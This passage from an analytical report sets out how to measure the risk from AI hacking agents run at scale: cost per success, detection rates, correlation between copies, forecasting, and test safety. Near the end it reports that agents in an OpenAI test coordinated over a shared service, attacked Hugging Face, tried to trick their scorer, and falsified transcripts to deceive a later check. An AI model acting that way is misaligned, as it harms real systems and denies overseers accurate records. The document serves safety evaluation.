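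Lawful software is therefore a reasonable stand-in for harms in which people still do essential work, such as making a pathogen or negotiating a ransom, but a poor one for automated intrusion. Demirer and colleagues warn that their figures may not apply outside software.

### When one score is enough

Measuring the success rate per task is enough when that rate is already high on realistic targets and a single success would be catastrophic. The developer then needs strong safeguards whether an attacker has one agent or a thousand. It is also enough when something outside the model, such as a scarce biological sample, limits the attacker to one or two attempts.

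For a campaign of many attempts, multiplying the score by the number of attempts gives a fair estimate of the total harm only if all of these conditions hold:

- The attacker tries each target about once, and the targets resemble those in the test.
- Agents cannot use anything left over from their own or each other's earlier attempts.
- Defenders do not change their behaviour during the campaign.
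- The agents in the test had as large a budget per attempt as the attacker's agents.
- Each success causes similar harm without much further human work.

Sending the same scam to a million strangers comes fairly close to meeting the conditions under which skill per task is the right thing to measure, while a month-long intrusion into one bank meets almost none of them.

The score understates the danger if the evaluators stopped agents too early, or if real attackers can save progress, share it or supply missing information. It overstates the danger if the attacker keeps returning to a target the agent can't break, if real defenders are more alert than those in the test, or if scarce human labour limits the later stages.

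Both kinds of error can affect the same result. The first version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, was still improving near its token limit, so AISI expects it would have done better with more tokens. But AISI also says its ranges lack some security features and are easier targets than real networks. It concluded only that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to the network. These errors may not cancel out, so the success rate against a real company could be well above or well below 30%.

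## What would a test of scale-driven risk have to measure?

Analysts need at least ten quantities to estimate the harm from a whole campaign. Evaluators could measure most of them with the agents and simulated networks they already have. The last two in the table depend mainly on the attacker and the victims.

| Quantity | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Success against budget | Give each run a very large budget and record when it succeeds |
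| Cost per success | Divide the cost of all runs, including failures, by the number of successes, at several budgets |
| Attempts per day | Time complete runs with many agents working at once |
| Correlation between copies | Run several copies on each target and count how often they succeed or fail together |
| Progress retention | Stop an agent partway, let the defenders respond, and see how far along a new run can start |
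| Time until an agent stalls | Score progress every hour on a task too long to finish |
| Gain from coordination | Compare communicating and isolated agents with the same total computing |
| Chance of detection per attempt | Count how many attempts the defenders of a test network notice |
| Agents an actor can afford | Divide the actor's money by the price of running one agent, then check the available hardware |
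| Harm per success | Use records of past incidents |

Correlation takes the most explaining. Suppose a share *p* of single attempts succeed, and two copies of a model both succeed on a share *q* of targets. The correlation between them is

$$\rho = \frac{q-p^2}{p(1-p)}$$

If *p* is 10%, two independent copies would both succeed on 1% of targets. If they both succeed on 4%, the correlation is one third. Part of that correlation comes from the targets, because some are easier for every agent. Evaluators can repeat the measurement with two different models to estimate how much comes from the copies' shared training.

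Evaluators should count attempts per day at close to the scale that worries them. A hundred agents may not do a hundred times as much as one if they compete for hardware or wait for a person to restart them. Companies also limit how many requests a customer can send. OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues unusually high limits so that they could analyse the Hugging Face incident quickly, but an attacker with an ordinary account would not have those limits.

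The number of agents an actor can afford varies widely. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) mentions costs as low as $50 to $100 per attack, so $100,000 would pay for 1,000 to 2,000 attacks. AI developers work on a much larger scale. In September 2026, Anthropic reported about 30,000 agents running at once on one of its internal platforms. At the speed and price of GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, that many agents would finish about 47,000 runs a day, at a cost of nearly $8 million a day. Few criminals could pay that. But if a developer's own agents misbehaved, the developer would be covering the cost, so hardware and monitoring would limit the agents rather than money.

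Once evaluators know how much progress a failure erases, they can also decide which steps to test most. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues divide a task into stretches between checkpoints. An attacker with enough tries will almost certainly get through the short stretches, so testing those adds little information. When the overall risk is small, the most efficient plan spreads the test runs evenly over the steps in the longer stretches, which remain hard. This result doesn't account for the work of preparing a starting point for each step.

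### An invented example

Suppose an attacker has $100,000 and can use the same agent for short or long attempts. A short attempt costs $2 and succeeds 1% of the time, while a long attempt costs $20 and succeeds 6% of the time. These numbers are invented.

| | Short attempts | Long attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 1% | 6% |
| Attempts that $100,000 buys | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| Expected successes if nobody stops the attacker | 500 | 300 |
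| Expected attempts if each has a 0.1% chance of ending the campaign | 1,000 | about 990 |
| Expected successes in that case | 10 | about 60 |

The long attempts score much higher on the test, but each success costs $333, compared with $200 for the short ones. An attacker whom nobody can stop therefore does better with short attempts. But if each attempt has a 0.1% chance of ending the campaign, the attacker can expect only about 1,000 attempts and will leave most of the money unspent. In that case, long attempts produce six times as many successes.

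With a total budget *M*, a cost per attempt *c*, a success rate *p*, and a chance *d* that an attempt ends the campaign, the calculation is

$$\text{expected successes} = p \times \frac{1-(1-d)^{M/c}}{d}$$

When *d* is tiny, the fraction is close to *M*/*c*, the number of attempts the budget buys. For larger *d*, it is close to 1/*d* and hardly depends on the budget.

In this example, the two methods each produce roughly 280 successes when *d* is about 1 in 39,000. By the rule of three, evaluators would need about 117,000 attempts, none of which ended the campaign, to show directly that *d* is lower than that. They could instead measure the stages that lead to an attacker's removal. If 5% of attempts set off an alert, staff investigate 20% of alerts, and 10% of investigations end the campaign, *d* is 0.1%. Each stage is common enough to measure with a few hundred observations.

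The example also assumes that long and short attempts are equally easy to notice, but a longer attempt gives defenders more time and more evidence. If each long attempt had a 1% chance of ending the campaign, the attacker could expect to make only about 100 of them and succeed six times, fewer than the ten successes from short attempts. Evaluators therefore have to measure both detection and success at each budget.

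The attacker's goal matters too. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of ending the campaign, the chance of at least one success is 91% with short attempts and 98% with long ones. An attacker who needs only one success therefore gains little from long attempts, even though their expected number of successes is six times as high.

### Combining the quantities into a risk estimate

Researchers have built models that turn quantities like these into estimates of risk. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind start from the cost of each stage of an attack. They argue that the main danger of advanced AI in hacking is that it could make expensive stages cheap. They distinguish "capability uplift", which lets more people carry out sophisticated attacks, from "throughput uplift", which makes attacks faster and more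 numerous.

Their method has four steps. They choose typical attacks, find the stages that hold attackers back, test whether AI makes those stages cheaper, and combine the results into a score for the change in cost. To choose the attacks, they analysed more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and settled on seven types.

Ten security specialists at Google guessed how many working days and how much money it would take to repeat 13 major past attacks without AI. Rodriguez and colleagues called a stage of an attack a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the total. Preparing the tools was a bottleneck in nine cases and averaged about 36% of the total. Gathering information about the target was a bottleneck in seven and averaged about 19%.

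These shares limit how much throughput can grow. If AI made tool preparation free and changed nothing else, an attacker with a fixed budget could afford about 1.6 times as many attacks. If it also made gathering information free, the attacker could afford about 2.2 times as many. But an attacker may be able to reuse the same tools on many victims. The experts estimated the cost of a single attack, so their figures don't measure how much less it would cost to attack a second victim.

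Rodriguez and colleagues want evaluators to measure how well an AI model can repeat a task on many targets, along with time, success rate and the expertise required, but their own results are mostly success rates. They gave Gemini 2.0 Flash, which newer models have long since overtaken, 50 hacking challenges with at most 30 commands for each, and it solved 11. They concluded that AI at the time mainly increased attackers' speed and scale. Success rates on separate challenges can't establish that conclusion, though it may well be right.

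SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management, led a project that explicitly estimates the number of attacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* models nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, success rate and damage, as in the example of the ten gangs. The baseline figures, for a world without useful AI, come from incident data and expert review.

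To account for AI, SaferAI's team told experts which benchmark task was the hardest a model could complete in a single try, and asked how each input would change. Even the estimates of attack volume therefore start from a per-task score. In the companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), experts who estimate frequency have to consider that AI may let attackers make more attempts and may attract less skilled people. An earlier exercise, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), dealt only with the chance of success, starting from 25% without AI. It found that models of the time might provide an uplift of 5 to 10%.

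SaferAI used human specialists to estimate the effect of AI in only one of its nine scenarios, ransomware attacks against small companies. Nine specialists took part, and each had to make 50 separate estimates. For the other eight scenarios, the team used Claude Sonnet 4.5 in five professional personas, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

According to the models, AI from late 2025 increased risk in seven of the nine scenarios. The number of attacks rose most for phishing and data theft, but the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor to the change in risk. The simulated experts attributed this to attackers' lack of infrastructure and the greater risk of getting caught if they attacked more often.

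This is weak evidence against worrying about scale, for two reasons. SaferAI's team counted attackers separately from the attempts each one makes, so the total volume could matter more than either part. The simulated experts also seem least reliable on volume. In the one scenario that human experts also estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human figures on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attempts were often lower, by up to 70%. The human experts also disagreed with each other most about quantities.

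SaferAI's team advises against basing decisions on the exact numbers. The models also leave out defenders' responses, which a large rise in attacks would probably provoke.

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) similarly multiply attack volume, success rate and harm, then multiply the result by a factor for how freely people can use the model. Their evidence for the success rate comes from The Last Ones, with a fixed budget of 100 million tokens. They no longer use Cybench, one of SaferAI's two benchmarks, because the best models solve about 93% of it.

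Anterola and colleagues' central estimate is that a developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of its level under public access to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year. That implies about $67 billion a year in added harm with public access. They chose the volumes, success rates and access factors themselves, and present the result as an illustration. Even the measured input is very imprecise. GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 runs, so its true success rate could be anywhere from 3% to 56%. That range alone would make an estimate of harm vary nearly twentyfold.

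They also propose that developers add safeguards once a model's success rate on the whole attack is distinguishable from zero, meaning that the lower end of its confidence interval is above zero. This requirement is meant to keep one lucky run from triggering the safeguards, but with the type of interval they chose, a single success is enough. The outcome also depends heavily on the number of runs. A model with a 1% success rate would trigger the safeguards about 10% of the time in a test with ten runs and 63% of the time in a test with a hundred.

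Separate estimates show where experts disagree, and researchers can replace a guess about attempts per day or the chance of detection with a measurement. A commenter on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a LessWrong forum post, doubts that estimates should rely on benchmark scores and suspects that experts would do better if they saw everything a model can do and estimated the annual harm directly. That could give a better total, but researchers couldn't replace part of a single overall guess with a measurement.

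### Experiments that could replace the guesses

The simplest improvement is to record more data from the long runs that some evaluators already do. AISI now tests leading models at several budgets, including very large ones for the hardest tasks. If evaluators recorded spending, elapsed time, partial progress and alerts throughout each run, they could work out how success varies with budget, how much each success costs, how fast the agent works and where it stalls. They should also repeat a few runs with a small budget that is enforced and disclosed to the agent, in case that changes how it works.

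Measuring the gain from coordination takes more care, because agents that communicate are not independent. A thousand agents on one message board amount to a single observation, since one good idea or false belief can affect them all. Evaluators would therefore need many separate groups. They could compare ten groups of 20 communicating agents with ten sets of 20 isolated agents, giving each group or set the same total budget. Even if eight communicating groups and three isolated sets succeeded, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 7% of the time.

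Two further conditions would help to explain any difference. In one, a single agent would get the whole group's computing budget, to show whether extra computing alone could explain it. In the other, agents would work one after another, each starting from the previous agent's notes. If these agents did as well as the communicating group, the benefit would come from preserving earlier progress rather than from working together at the same time.

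For the success rate itself, it is better to test many different targets than to attack a few repeatedly. If evaluators make *r* runs on each target and *n* runs in total, correlated results carry about as much information as

$$\frac{n}{1+(r-1)\rho}$$

independent runs. With the correlation of one third from the earlier example, 1,000 runs compare as follows:

| Design | Equivalent independent runs |
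|---|---|
| 10 targets, 100 runs each | 29 |
| 100 targets, 10 runs each | 250 |
| 500 targets, 2 runs each | 750 |
| 1,000 targets, 1 run each | 1,000 |

A single run on each target gives the most precise average but no information about correlation. Two runs on each of 500 targets would measure both the average and the correlation. Those 1,000 runs would cost $10,000 at AISI's average of $10 a run, or $168,000 at the median price of a GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy. Neither figure includes the work of building 500 different targets. Evaluators could reduce that work by varying the software, layout and defences of a few basic networks, but if the variants are too similar, the test will overstate how well an agent does on unfamiliar networks.

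The largest omission from current tests is active defenders. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) notes that the test networks where models completed multistep attacks had no active defences, and that models cannot yet carry out a whole attack on a well-defended target alone. A test with a real security team could measure how many of the agent's attempts the team notices, how long it takes to notice them, and what the agent still controls after the team responds. The test should last long enough for the team to remove the agent several times.

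Paying a security team for weeks would be expensive. As a cheaper first step, evaluators could mix recordings of agents' activity with ordinary network traffic and ask defenders to pick out the attacks. This would measure how likely defenders are to detect an agent, and many teams could examine the same recordings. Evaluators would still need some live tests, because recordings could not show how an agent would adapt after someone blocked it.

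### Forecasting from cheaper runs

Nobody can afford to test every model with the budget of a large criminal group or a state. AISI is developing methods to predict performance at high budgets from cheaper runs, but it still lists whether this can work as an open question. In the meantime, it is trying to define a "minimum informative budget" by checking whether more computing still lets a model complete harder tasks.

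Small errors grow quickly in such forecasts. Suppose a model succeeds in 40% of runs at 50 million tokens, and evaluators estimate that each doubling of the budget adds between three and seven percentage points. At a billion tokens, the forecast would range from 53% to 70%. The true figure could be below 53% if the curve levels off. If no runs at smaller budgets succeed, evaluators have no curve to extend and must rely on partial progress.

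Results from older models may not help much in predicting how newer ones will do. Newer models usually gain more from a larger budget, but AISI found that they did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the test. Evaluators could check a forecasting method by completing some expensive runs, predicting their results from the first tenth of each, and publishing the errors.

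Forecasting what a group will do from the behaviour of a few agents is even harder. The message board that led to the attack on Hugging Face had existed for about ten hours before its main coordinator arrived, so a five-hour test would have ended before the group was organised.

Evaluators could also discover dangerous abilities late if they have too few tests of campaigns. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) describes a theoretical model in which evaluators report the highest level of danger that any of their tests detects. This estimate is a lower bound, and it falls further below the truth where tests are sparse. If the tests are evenly spread, halving their number roughly doubles the expected shortfall. Evaluators have many tests of single tasks and few of campaigns, so they would probably notice a new hacking skill long before they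 noticed that agents could sustain or coordinate an attack.

Bova and colleagues recommend dividing effort between tests near the current estimate and tests for more severe dangers. But their model puts all dangers on one scale, so it can't represent a trade-off between skill and volume like the one in the invented example.

### The cost of reading the results

Running thousands of agents may cost less than finding out what they did. During their six days at OpenAI, Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 in API credits (prepaid use of AI models), which the company provided free. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts to analyse, as well as the contents of the message board. That is about $300 per transcript, though the credits also covered their experiments and the analysis of the messages. At that price, studying 30,000 agents would cost over $9 million.

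The findings were uncertain despite the money spent. Wijk and colleagues had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. For instance, the AI system that sorted the messages had so much trouble distinguishing attempts to trick the scorer from attempts to tamper with logs that the researchers combined the two categories. The data also lacked any communication that the agents being studied had outside the main message board.

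The agents had also falsified part of the record. They believed that a second check would examine their transcripts, and worked out how to make it look as if they had run a different command. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications of this kind in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. A test of scale therefore needs records that the agents cannot alter, preferably from the target computers as well as the agents' own transcripts.

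Evaluators can measure most of the ten quantities without reading every transcript. Automatic logs can record the number of attempts, their cost and duration, and which ones succeeded or set off an alert. Evaluators mainly need transcripts to find cheating and to understand how agents cooperated. A random sample of 300 transcripts would show how common a behaviour is to within about six percentage points. It would still have a 74% chance of missing something that only one agent in a thousand does, which might be organising the other agents.

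### Tests that attack real systems

Large tests of hacking agents have already caused real attacks, including the one on Hugging Face. To make a test of scale informative, evaluators switch off safeguards, give agents large budgets, let them communicate and set them tasks they may not be able to solve. These conditions also make the test more dangerous. A flaw that affects one run in ten thousand would probably show up in a test with tens of thousands of runs, though it would rarely matter in a test with ten.

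According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI's agents found each other through a shared service for installing software, which did not keep different users' activity separate. The same failure would ruin an experiment on coordination, because agents in the isolated comparison group could contact each other. Evaluators would need to give each agent in that group its own copy of every service and check throughout the test that no messages get through.

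Evaluators could also run the whole test on computers with no physical connection to the internet, and have people outside the project confirm this before the test starts. But real attackers have the internet, so a sealed test may understate what agents can do. Providing offline copies of public websites and software would restore some realism without exposing anyone else's systems.

A test would be safer if it started with small groups and added agents only after evaluators had studied the previous results. Evaluators should increase the number of agents and the length of the test separately, so that they can tell which one caused a change in behaviour. A harmless pilot would still offer only limited reassurance, because most agents in OpenAI's test never joined the message board, and those that did spent more than two days on other projects before they attacked Hugging Face.
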